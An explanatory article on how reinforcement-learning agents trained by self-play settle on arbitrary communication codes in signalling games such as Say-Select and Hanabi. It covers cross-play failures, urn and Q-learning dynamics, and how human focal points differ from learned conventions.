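# Arbitrary and intuitive conventions in agents trained by reinforcement learning to coordinate

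## Signalling games, conventions and training by self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. Two agents can learn together and receive the same rewards. If one observes something the other needs to know, they have to develop a code for communicating it. Usually several codes would work equally well, but a newcomer could guess some of them immediately, while others make sense only to the pair that learned them.

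*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) introduces a small game, Say-Select, that shows the difficulty. Five numbered balls lie in front of two players, Alice and Bob. A random number of the balls are worth +1 and the rest −1. Alice can see the values, but Bob is blindfolded. On each turn Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or quits, which ends the game. Both players receive the value of the ball he picks. The ball then goes back on the table with its value set to −1.

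Suppose balls 1 and 5 are the good ones. Alice says "1", Bob picks up ball 1, and the team has one point. Alice says "5", Bob picks up ball 5, and the team has two. Every ball left on the table is now worth −1. Alice says "5" again, and Bob quits.

Most readers will have guessed that Bob should pick the ball whose number Alice says, and quit when she repeats a number. Ball 5 is worth nothing now that Bob has picked it, so a partner who wanted points would not send him back to it while a good ball remained. A repeated number can therefore only mean that nothing is left to collect.

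But Alice and Bob could have used a code in which each number means the next ball up, so "1" means ball 2, "2" means ball 3, and "5" wraps round to ball 1. Repetition would still mean "quit". The same episode would then run as follows.

| Turn | Alice says (same-number code) | Alice says (shifted code) | Bob's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | picks ball 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | picks ball 5 | +1 |
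| 3 | 5 | 4 | quits | none |

The score is 2 in both columns. Training also produces codes like the shifted one in practice. When Hu and Sadigh trained the two players with an ordinary reinforcement learning method and changed only the random seed between runs, Bob learned different codes. The two that they print both earn the maximum score, and neither is the same-number code. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in a variant with exactly two good balls, where the ordinary learner solved the game quickly but did not arrive at the code that people prefer.

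### Lewis's signalling games

Say-Select is a signalling game, a kind of game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his book *Convention* (1969). In such a game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees the signal but not the state, then acts. Both want the act to fit the state.

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) defines a signalling game formally with a set of states S, a set of messages M, a set of acts A, and a probability for each state. The sender's strategy σ assigns to each state a probability distribution over messages, and the receiver's strategy ρ assigns to each message a probability distribution over acts. Both players receive the payoff u(s, a) when the receiver performs act a in state s, so the message affects the payoff only through the receiver's act.

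In the smallest such game there are two equally likely states, two messages and two acts, and the players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it does not. A signalling system is a pair of strategies that coordinates perfectly and so earns the highest possible payoff. This game has two signalling systems, one in which message 0 goes with state 0 and message 1 with state 1, and one in which the messages are swapped. The players can also get stuck with a lower payoff. If the sender sends the same message in both states, the receiver can only guess, and the average payoff is one half.

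In Say-Select, Bob has six possible actions (five balls and quitting) but Alice has only five numbers, so a single number cannot pick out every action. Bob's choice must also depend on Alice's previous number, which is why Hu and Sadigh let him observe her last two numbers.

### What makes a code a convention

A signalling system in use is one of Lewis's main examples of a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition, which concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. For R to be a convention, everyone must conform to it, expect the others to conform, and have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that everyone conform to R, provided that at least all but one do. There must also be an alternative regularity R′, incompatible with R,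 that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it. All of these conditions must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The standard example is driving on the right, with driving on the left as R′. The clause about R′ captures the idea that a convention could have been otherwise, which is what philosophers mean by calling conventions arbitrary. In that sense, the same-number code in Say-Select is exactly as arbitrary as the shifted one. It differs in that an outsider would expect it, but this depends on the outsiders and has to be tested by experiment.

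Taken strictly, the definition hardly fits trained agents, because a table of learned numbers does not hold beliefs about what its partner knows that it knows. Philosophers have criticised the requirement for such beliefs on other grounds. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with comparable effort. Agents that reach different codes in different training runs fit that description fairly well. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, treated arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends in part on how likely a solution is to emerge. On that view, a code that turned up in nearly every run would be less arbitrary than one that turned up in a few.

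A second worry is that a single training process shapes both players, so the pair begins to look like one agent coordinating with itself. Andrei Marmor denied that anyone can have a convention alone, because coordination problems come from not knowing what the other person will do. *Convention for One* (2026) replies with everyday examples. Kate takes a pill during the night and cannot remember in the morning whether she has taken it, so she starts tipping over the medicine bottle as a signal to herself. The code is arbitrary, since an upright bottle could just as well have meant "taken". It works for her, but a visitor who found the bottle on its side would learn nothing from it.

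### Joint policies, self-play and cross-play

An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action for every history of what the agent has seen and done. The policies of all the players make up a joint policy. In the games discussed here the players have a common reward, meaning that every point goes to all of them equally, so nobody gains by misleading a partner. A joint policy π has an expected total reward, J(π), and is optimal if no other joint policy has a higher one. Because optimality is a property of the joint policy, whether Bob's half of a code is good depends on the policy Alice follows.

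In self-play, agents train with the same partners that they will meet in testing. It is the usual way to train cooperative agents, and it needs no data from people. Each training run begins from a seed, a number that fixes all of the run's random choices, such as which balls are good in each game and when an agent tries something new. Cross-play takes players from separate runs and tests them together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of two joint policies i and j by pairing them both ways round and taking the mean:

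J(i, j) = ½ [ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²) ]

The superscripts mark the role, so πᵢ¹ is run i's policy for the first player and πⱼ² is run j's policy for the second. In the two-state signalling game, suppose run i ended in one signalling system and run j in the other. Each run scores 1 in self-play. When the two runs are paired, the receiver performs the wrong act every time, whichever run supplies the sender, so the cross-play score is 0.

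The same thing can happen in Say-Select. Suppose Alice uses the same-number code and Bob uses the shifted one, with balls 1 and 5 good as before. She says "1" and he picks up ball 2, which loses the team a point. Ball 1 is still worth picking up, so she may well say "1" again, and Bob quits when he hears the repetition. The team finishes on −1 instead of 2, although both agents did what they were trained to do.

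To test a training method, researchers run it with many seeds and compare the average self-play score with the average cross-play score. According to *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), a large gap shows that the agents rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions formed in training. But in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five seeds did about as well with partners from other runs as with their own. Different seeds can also arrive at the same convention by chance. *PopGen* (2026) trained five batches of four seeds by self-play in a game where partners settle on one of four landmarks. Only one batch covered all four landmarks, and in another all four policies chose the western one.

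A small gap shows that the runs agree with one another, but they could all use the same code that no person would guess.

### How Q-learning works

The ordinary method in the Say-Select experiments was Q-learning. Each player keeps a table with an entry Q(h, a) for every history h that it can distinguish and every action a. The entry is an estimate of the total reward to come if the player takes a now and acts well afterwards. After each move the player corrects one entry:

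Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the history after the move, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available at h′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new evidence. Hu and Sadigh used a learning rate of 0.02.

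Bob's table has an entry for picking ball 3 after Alice has opened with "3". If this entry starts at 0, ball 3 is good (so r is 1), and the table's values for the next turn are still 0, the entry rises to 0.02. It would take 35 such successes in a row to raise it from 0 to above one half. Alice's table is changing at the same time, by the same rule and from the same rewards, so each player is adapting to a partner who is still learning.

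A player that always took the action with the highest entry might never discover a better one. To make the agents explore, Hu and Sadigh had each player act at random with probability ε = 0.15 and otherwise take the action with the highest entry. Early on, when the entries are nearly equal, these random moves and the luck of the first few games strongly influence which number comes to stand for which ball.

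### Measuring the distance between two policies

Some training methods add a pull towards a policy fixed in advance, and to set the strength of the pull one needs a measure of how far the learner has strayed. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

where the sum runs over all actions a. Suppose that an agent has two actions and takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. If the agent also chose evenly, it would be zero. The measure is not symmetric: swap the two distributions and the result is about 0.51. It also becomes infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the reference policy gives no probability at all, so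 a reference policy that rules an action out completely is a severe constraint.

Freeborn uses the same quantity to measure how much information a signal conveys. In the two-state game, each state has probability 1/2 for the receiver before the message. After a message from a working signalling system, one state has probability 1. The divergence of the later probabilities from the earlier ones, using base-2 logarithms, is exactly one bit.

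### Hanabi

Say-Select is small enough to write out in full. For a harder test, researchers often use Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

The deck has five colours with ten cards in each: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour together, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player takes one of three actions.

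- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that has it. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) stresses that the hint must be complete: a player who hints "red" cannot leave out one of the red cards. A hint costs one of the eight hint tokens with which the team starts, and with no tokens left nobody can hint.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away face up and the team regains a token. This is possible only when it has fewer than eight.
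- **Play.** The player puts a card down without necessarily knowing what it is. If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the stack, and a completed stack earns back a token. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. It also ends when the deck runs out, though the rules in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) give everyone one last turn first. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it has lost all three lives. A pair with 20 cards on the stacks and one life left can therefore lose all 20 points by misreading a single hint.

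Unlike the numbers in Say-Select, hints in Hanabi have a literal meaning that the rules guarantee. "Blue" means that the indicated cards are blue and the others are not. But players have only eight hint tokens, so they use conventions to convey more with each hint. Hu and Sadigh report that many experienced players use colour hints for cards to play now and rank hints for cards to keep, such as the last remaining red 3. Under this convention, if a player hints "blue" before anyone has played a card, the partner can infer that the hinted card is a blue 1. Other pairs could swap the two roles and do just as well. But if a player who uses one convention is paired with a player who uses the other, a hint meant to save a card will get it played.

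## Why reward leaves the convention open, and how training picks one

A pair of agents loses no reward if both swap the two kinds of hint in Hanabi or shift every number in Say-Select. In a signalling game, this is because the message affects the payoff only through the receiver's act. If the sender swaps two messages wherever it uses them and the receiver swaps its interpretations to match, every state still leads to the same act, so the expected reward stays the same. A learner guided only by reward therefore has no reason to prefer one version to the other.

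### Counting the perfect codes

Suppose a game has n equally likely states, n messages and n acts, and each state has one right act. To coordinate perfectly, the sender must use a different message in each state. The first state can take any of the n messages, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, which makes n × (n − 1) × … × 1, or n!, ways to assign them. For each assignment, only one way of reading the messages always leads the receiver to the right act, so there are n! perfect codes. *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (Shearer, 2025) gives the same total for the signalling systems in such a game. There are 2 perfect codes for two states, 6 for three, 120 for five and 40,320 for eight.

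Suppose two training runs each end in a perfect code, so each sender scores 1 with its own receiver, and every code was equally likely in both runs. If the sender from one run is paired with the receiver from the other, the receiver acts correctly in a given state only if both runs use the same message for that state. The second run was equally likely to give the state any of the n messages, so the chance of a match is 1/n. This holds for every state, whichever run supplies the sender, so the average cross-play score is also 1/n. A receiver that ignored the messages and always performed the same act would score the same, so on average the mixed pair does no better than a pair that cannot communicate.

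Individual pairings vary a good deal around that average. With five states, fix the first run's code and compare it with each of the 120 codes that the second run might have learned:

| States on which the two codes agree | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 |

More than a third of the pairings fail in every state, and one in 120 works perfectly. Two codes cannot agree on exactly four states, because only one state would then be left for the last message.

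*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes two robots that meet head-on and avoid a collision if both swerve to their left or both to their right. Robots trained by self-play learn one of these two conventions at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

Longer training would not help, because once a pair earns the full reward in every state, it has nothing to gain from changing its code, and a player who changed alone would lose reward.

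### How many codes work in Say-Select

Hu and Sadigh say only that Say-Select has numerous equally good joint policies, but the rules imply at least 120, assuming for simplicity that every game starts with at least one good ball. Alice's five numbers in the same-number code can be relabeled in 5! = 120 ways, and each earns the maximum reward if Bob reads the numbers accordingly. The shifted code is one of the 120.

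In all of these codes, each number stands for one fixed ball. That uses up all five numbers, but Alice still needs a way to tell Bob to quit. The only number she can spare is the one for the ball Bob has just collected, which is now worth −1, because any of the other four balls might still be good. The numbers for balls he collected earlier would also be free, but Bob sees only her last two numbers and cannot tell which those are. Repeating a number therefore has to mean "quit" if Alice is to be able to call for the remaining good balls in any order.

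If Alice plans her order, still more codes work. Suppose she and Bob agree that "2" means "quit" when it comes straight after "1", and that after any other number a repetition means "quit", as before. Alice can no longer send Bob to ball 2 immediately after ball 1, but when both balls are good she can call for ball 2 first and lose nothing. The meaning of "2" now depends on the number before it, which would confuse a newcomer, but the score is as high as in the same-number code. The total number of codes that work is therefore well above 120.

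Even if training chose uniformly from only the 120 simplest codes, fifty runs would have about a one-in-three chance of producing the same-number code at least once.

### How the first success breaks the tie

If the rewards don't favour one code over another, something else in training must determine which one the agents adopt. This process is easiest to follow in a model that replaces the learner's table with urns of labelled balls. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) analysed this model in *Learning to signal* for the game with two equally likely states.

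The sender has one urn for each state, with balls marked A and B for the two signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, with balls marked 1 and 2 for the two acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back. If the act matches the state, each adds another ball of the kind they drew to the urn they drew from. If it does not, the urns stay as they were.

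The rule implements a principle from psychology, Richard Herrnstein's matching law, which holds that individuals choose each behaviour in proportion to the payoffs it has brought them so far.

At the start, the players succeed half the time, and the four ways to succeed (in state 1 or 2, using signal A or B) are equally likely. Suppose the first success happens in state 1 with signal A. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls marked 1 and one marked 2. If state 1 comes up again, the probability of succeeding with A is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44, and the probability of succeeding with B is 1/3 × 1/2, or 0.17. The total probability of success in state 1 is now 0.61, up from 0.50.

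The same success also affects state 2, where the players have not yet succeeded. The sender still picks A and B equally often there, but the receiver now answers A with act 2 only one time in three. A therefore leads to success with probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.17, while B still does so with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. The players are now slightly worse at state 2 overall, but their successes there are more likely to come with B. If they next succeed in state 2 with B, a code begins to form. Each figure in the table is rounded and assumes that the state in its row has come up.

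| Probability of success | At the start | After a success in state 1 with A | After a further success in state 2 with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In state 1, by way of A | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In state 1, by way of B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| In state 2, by way of A | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| In state 2, by way of B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Average over both states | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The second success could also have come in state 2 with A. A would then have worked equally well in both states, and the players would have been back at 0.50.

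To prove what happens in the long run, Argiento and colleagues track the contents of the sender's two urns. Let x with a subscript stand for a share of all the sender's balls, so that x₁ₐ is the share that are A balls in the urn for state 1. Then define

D = x₁ₐ x₂ᵦ − x₁ᵦ x₂ₐ

where the subscripts a and β stand for signals A and B. D is zero when the sender uses A in the same proportion in both states, in which case the signal carries no information. It is positive when A goes mostly with state 1, and negative when A goes mostly with state 2. In the example above, D is 0 at the start, 0.04 after the first success and about 0.08 after the second. In a finished code it is 0.25 or −0.25.

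The key step in the proof is that learning tends to push D further from zero in whichever direction it already points. A chance success moves D off zero, and each later round, on average, strengthens the association formed by that success. Argiento and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds tends to 1 as play continues. When every urn starts with one ball of each kind, each of the two codes emerges with probability 1/2.

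This result shows that two learners who follow a very simple rule, with no plan and no shared language, are certain to reach a perfect code in the limit, and that each possible perfect code is equally likely. It does not establish how many rounds they need.

### Codes with synonyms and shared signals

Urn learners are no longer certain to reach a perfect code when there are more than two states. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, ran each game a thousand times in simulation, with a million rounds per run. The share of runs that failed to reach near-perfect signalling was 9.6% with three states and three signals, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight of each.

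Their example of a failure has three states. The sender sends signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and picks at random between signals 2 and 3 in state 3. The receiver takes signals 2 and 3 to mean state 3, and guesses between states 1 and 2 after signal 1. The two agents always succeed in state 3 and half the time in the other two states, so their average score is 2/3.

Neither player can improve on this alone. If the sender switched to a separate signal for each state, the receiver would still guess on signal 1 and still read signal 2 as state 3. The pair would then succeed half the time in state 1, never in state 2 and always in state 3, for an average of 1/2. Both players would have to change together, and urn learning gives them no way to coordinate the change.

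In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) worked out which codes can survive in the long run, for any number of states and signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average during learning and eventually settles. A state and a signal are linked if the players keep using them together. In the limit, these links divide the states and signals into separate groups, each containing either a single state or a single signal. A group with one state and several signals is a set of synonyms. A group with one signal and several states is an informational bottleneck, because the receiver cannot tell those states apart. A code can contain both synonyms and bottlenecks, as in Barrett and Zollman's example, but no single link can belong to both.

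They also proved that learning has a positive probability of ending in any arrangement of this kind, including perfect codes and codes with synonyms and bottlenecks.

When several states share a signal in such a code, the receiver's probabilities of guessing each of them add up to 1, so the group contributes as much success as one state with its own signal. So does a state with several synonyms. The success rate is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of states. Three states in two groups give 2/3, and four states in three groups give 3/4, the rates that Barrett and Zollman observed in failed runs of those sizes. Five states in four groups would give 80%, the efficiency of an imperfect code that Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès draw as an illustration.

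Changes to the learning rule can make these failures rarer. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after each success and removed one after each failure in the eight-state game, the share of runs in the highest band of success rates rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. They also tested rules under which old experience fades, and at some settings almost no three-state run ended with a success rate below 0.8. They explain that forgetting helps because early partial success is then less likely to keep reinforcing a poor code.

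Removing balls after a failure, or letting old ones fade, makes the players more likely to reach a perfect code. Neither change favors a particular code, because both treat all the signals alike.

### From urns to Q-learning

Q-learners also build on early successes, but they commit to them faster than urn learners do. An urn learner chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's past success, while a Q-learner, except when it explores, takes the action with the highest Q-value, however narrow the lead.

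Two Q-learners play the two-state game with the settings Hu and Sadigh used (a learning rate of 0.02 and a 15% chance of a random move). All entries start at 0, and the players break ties at random. As before, the first success comes in state 1 with signal A. The sender's entry for A in state 1 and the receiver's entry for act 1 after A both rise from 0 to 0.02. These values are small, but they are now the highest in their rows, so each player takes the leading action with probability 0.925. This is the 0.85 probability of a non-random move plus half of the 0.15 probability of a random one.

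| Probability of success | At the start | Urn learners, after one success | Q-learners, after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| In state 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| In state 2, by way of A | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| In state 2, by way of B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After a single success, the Q-learners nearly always get state 1 right, and B is almost the only way to succeed in state 2. An occasional failure does not undo this, because if a wrong act earns 0, one failure lowers an entry of 0.02 only to 0.0196, which is still the highest in its row.

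Catteeuw and Manderick (2014) studied an extreme version of this behaviour, called win-stay/lose-inaction. A player following it changes its behaviour only after a success and never abandons a choice that has succeeded. They prove that this process always reaches optimal communication in Lewis signalling games, and predict that it takes N³ interactions when there are N equally likely states, or 125 for five states. Urn learning and Q-learning can both produce the same behaviour. A code learned this way records which signal happened to work first in each state. If the players choose evenly among the options they have not yet settled, every perfect code is equally likely.

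Ordinary Q-learning has no such guarantee. In *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, Bhatt and Buro (2021) trained a sender and a receiver separately by Q-learning in a game with three states, where some wrong acts still earned a partial reward. The receiver often settled on an inferior act in one of the states. They saw similar problems in games with randomly generated payoffs.

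Their remedy has the sender work out, for each possible message, how probable the current state would look to a receiver who knew the sender's habits, and then send the message that makes it most probable. This steers the sender away from messages it already uses in other states. With this rule, the agents reached an optimal policy in nearly all runs. But the payoff in these games does not depend on the message, so every optimal code has relabelled versions that score just as well.

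#### The two plain Q-learning codes

Say-Select is more complicated than these games because Alice has to learn what to do in many situations separately. Five balls, each good or bad, can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and her table has separate entries for each pattern and each ball Bob might have picked last. Bob's table links her choices across these situations.

Suppose Alice opens with "3" in an early game, and Bob happens to pick ball 2, which is good. His entry for ball 2 after an opening "3" goes up, so he becomes more likely to pick ball 2 the next time he hears "3". Opening with "3" now tends to earn reward in every pattern where ball 2 is good and lose a point in every pattern where it is bad. Alice can learn this pattern by pattern, and each time she acts on it, she gives Bob more reason to keep picking ball 2 after an opening "3".

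The same process can produce a signal for quitting. Suppose Bob hears "3", picks ball 2, and then hears "3" again. Ball 2 is now certain to be worth −1, so his entry for picking it at that point falls below 0. Quitting earns 0, so it is the better choice. Repetition can therefore come to mean "quit", whichever ball "3" stands for.

In this way, two runs that differ only in their random seeds can end in different codes with the same perfect score, as happened in the two runs Hu and Sadigh report.

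Two runs show that the seed can change the code, but they are too few to show how often each code turns up. The agents had no trouble finding a good solution. Hu and Sadigh note that exploration is not an issue in Say-Select, but they still needed a new method to get a policy that people would find natural.

### What tilts the draw

A convention can be arbitrary in Lewis's sense even if it is more or less likely to emerge than its alternatives. The outcome in the urn model is a coin toss only if everything is even at the start, and in practice something usually makes one convention more likely.

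A slight bias toward one code makes little difference to cross-play. In the two-state game, if training produces one code with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and only 0.52 when p is 0.6. When p is 0.9, 18% of pairings still fail completely.

#### Starting values

Argiento and colleagues note that their players still reach a perfect code if the urns start with other contents, but the two possible codes are then generally not equally likely. Adding an extra A ball to the sender's urn for state 1, and an extra ball marked 1 to the receiver's urn for A, is the same as starting the players just after a lucky success.

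Starting values also affect what Q-learners learn. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) examines a game with no signals, in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better if they cooperated. Two Q-learners that begin by always betraying each other can learn to cooperate, even without random exploration, if their initial value estimates are optimistic enough. The programmer sets these estimates directly when they are stored in a small table. In deep Q-learning they come from a neural network's random starting weights, so chance partly determines which convention the agents learn before they play their first game.

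#### Unequal frequencies and the order of signals

Urn learners find it harder to reach a perfect code when some states are more common than others. Barrett and Zollman explain that agents can do well enough by always guessing the most common state, so they come to use several signals for it. Because failure isn't penalized, they don't unlearn this habit.

But unequal states can favour one perfect code over another only if the signals also differ in some way. If the learners treat all the signals alike, swapping two signals gives a code that is exactly as likely as the original.

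Shearer's simulations have both kinds of difference. His sender considers the signals in a fixed order, moving on to signal 2 only if it decides against signal 1, and so on. Shearer proves that this rule always leads to a perfect code when there are as many signals as states, however common each state is. Once signal 1 is firmly attached to a state, the sender rarely reaches the later signals in that state, so they remain available for other states.

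In one test he ran 10,000 simulations with five states, the most common of which occurred about 32% of the time. Signal 1 came to stand for that state in 47.5% of runs, compared with the 20% expected if signals were assigned at random. It came to stand for each of the next two most common states in more than 20% of runs. If the signals are ordered from shortest to longest, this is a tendency to use short signals for common things, which makes communication more efficient. Even so, different runs often ended in different codes.

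#### The cost of signals

The relabelling argument fails entirely if some signals carry a larger penalty than others, because the message then affects the payoff. Suppose that one of two states comes up 90% of the time, that signal A has no penalty, and that signal B reduces the reward by 0.1 each time it is sent. A perfect code that uses A for the common state gives an average reward of 0.99, while the reverse code gives 0.91. The first code is therefore better, although a learner that had already settled on the second would still have to abandon it.

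#### The design of the learner

In Freeborn's example, two senders describe a professor's outfit, which is a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. Each sender has two signals, so together they have four combinations, which can match the four outfits in 4! = 24 ways. One sender reports the garment and the other the colour in only 8 of these. In the other 16, one sender's signal marks an odd grouping, such as "either a red dress or a blue suit". All 24 earn the full reward when the receiver hears both signals.

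Some designs do favour the tidier codes. Freeborn describes models by Jeffrey Barrett, Calvin Cochran and Brian Skyrms in which extra agents oversee the communication. In these models, each signal comes to cover a single feature if each signal carries a penalty or if efficiency is required. He also describes a model by Michael Franke in which a success strengthens similar states and signals as well as the ones just used.

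Two receivers that score the same with complete messages can behave very differently when part of a message is missing. The usual receiver learns each combination of signals as a separate item. Freeborn points out that it then keeps none of the meaning when one component is lost, even if the senders use a systematic code. His own receivers learn from the components, so hearing only "red" still rules out the blue outfits.

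The learner's design does not necessarily lead towards anything like human language either. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) starts from earlier findings that agents trained by reinforcement learning in Lewis games tend to develop languages with undesirable properties.

#### Who plays with whom

When more than two agents learn together, the outcome also depends on who meets whom. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lipowska and Lipowski, 2018) simulated large populations in which agents had to agree on a word for an object. The agents were urn learners, except that a word's advantage grew with the square of its weight, so early leads counted for more.

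When all 100,000 agents could meet one another, they quickly settled on a single word. When 10,000 agents sat on a square grid and spoke only to their neighbours, they split into areas that used one or the other of the two available words, and the boundaries between these areas hardly moved. On random networks, agents settled on a common word when they had ten contacts on average, but not when they had two or three. Agents from a single training run can therefore fail to coordinate with each other in the same way as agents from different seeds.

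Such a division is hard to undo because experience accumulates. If an urn holds 1,000 balls for one word and one ball for another, a success with the second word raises its count only to two. Lipowska and Lipowski addressed this by occasionally replacing an agent with a new one whose weights all started at 1, so it had no old habits to unlearn. The population then no longer got stuck in separate local codes.

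## What people expect a signal to mean, and how to test whether an agent agrees

People usually have a reason to connect a particular signal with a particular object, unlike the learners described so far, which began with none. Someone who has just read the rules of Say-Select and hears Alice say "1" will reach for ball 1, because the numbers match.

Bob's table has nothing equivalent. It has a row for an opening "1" and a column for picking ball 1, but the Q-learning update uses only the reward and the stored values, so it never compares the row's name with the column's. If a programmer replaced Alice's numbers with five nonsense words and repeated the run with the same random choices, only the table's headings would change.

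People also extend a pattern from one signal to the next. A person who learns that "1" means ball 2 and "2" means ball 3 will guess that "3" means ball 4. But Bob's entries for an opening "3" don't change until Alice opens with "3".

The order in which a program stores the actions can still favour one code by accident. If every entry starts at 0 and the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, Alice opens with "1" and Bob picks ball 1, which looks like understanding. But if the programmer had listed the balls from 5 down to 1, Bob would have picked ball 5.

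### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they cannot communicate. In his best-known example, two friends have lost each other in New York and each must decide where to meet. Any place will do if both choose it. People do much better than chance at such problems because some options, called focal points, stand out, and each person expects the other to notice this.

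Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, states Schelling's advice as a rule that players should look for an option with an attribute that no other option shares and that all the players are likely to notice. The same-number code in Say-Select fits the rule well. It is the only one of the 120 simplest codes in which every number stands for itself. A player who preferred a shifted code would have to decide how far to shift and in which direction. The code that runs backwards ("1" for ball 5, "2" for ball 4 and so on) is also unique, but few people would think of it first.

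Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested whether people choose differently when they need to match someone else. They asked people to name any flower, for example, or write down any year. One group could answer however they liked. The experimenters told each member of the other group that they had been paired at random with someone in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and should try to give the same answer as that person.

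The table uses the percentages Geurts reproduces. Its last two columns show the chance that two people picked at random from the same group would give the same answer. They include only the answers he lists, so the true chances are slightly higher.

| Question | Top answer, free choice | Top answer, trying to match | Chance of a match, free choice | Chance of a match, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
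| Any flower | rose, 35% | rose, 67% | 16% | 47% |
| Any year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% | 2% | 39% |
| Any colour | blue, 39% | red, 59% | 27% | 42% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% | 3% | 21% |

In all four cases, people matched more often when they tried to, and in three of them the most popular answer changed. The most popular color was blue when people chose freely and red when they tried to match. The number 1 was the answer of 4.5% of people choosing freely and 40% of those trying to match. Asking people which code they like is therefore a poor way to find out which code they would expect from a partner.

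Even on the number question, where 1 is an obvious choice because it is the smallest positive number, most people wrote something else. A convention can be intuitive even if not everybody expects it, so an experiment should report what share of people do.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that noticing a focal point does not make it rational to choose it. It makes sense for Alice to choose the obvious option only if she has reason to think that Bob will. Bob likewise needs reason to think that Alice will, so neither has an independent reason to choose it. Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict. People are not perfectly rational, and they can reasonably take this into account when predicting each other's choices. If Alice knows that people tend to choose the obvious option, the regress ends because she already has reason to expect that Bob will choose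 it.

That reply depends on a fact about people that nobody could work out from the game's rules and rewards. Treutlein and colleagues make the same distinction, separating solutions based on a problem's structure from solutions that use outside information, such as what New York's landmarks mean to its residents. They study only the first kind. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes labels as very effective in games where every way of coordinating gives the same payoff. The choice among the perfect codes of Say-Select is such a case.

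### Building a code without shared labels

Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied the opposite situation in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990). Their players face the same coordination problem repeatedly but have no common names for the options, so neither can plan to choose "the first one" or "the red one". They can only choose at random until their past choices give them something to refer to. Once they happen to coordinate, "what we both did last time" identifies a single option that they can repeat.

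Suppose two players are trying to choose the same one of two unnamed options, and each sees what the other chose after every round. They match with probability one half in each round, so they need two rounds on average. After a mismatch, they can only tell the options apart as "mine" and "yours", which does not help them agree. With three options, they match in the first round only a third of the time, but after a mismatch both can choose the one option neither has tried. They then need only 5/3 rounds on average, so three unnamed options are easier to coordinate on than two.

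A sender and receiver with two nonsense symbols can use history in a similar way. If the receiver correctly answers the first symbol with act 1, people will normally conclude that this symbol goes with state 1 and the other with state 2. The urn learners of Argiento and colleagues, by contrast, had an average success rate of only 0.51 after their first success. A failure is harder for people to use, because the sender could either keep the symbol's meaning and wait for the receiver to adapt, or switch to the receiver's reading. If both adapt at once, they fail again.

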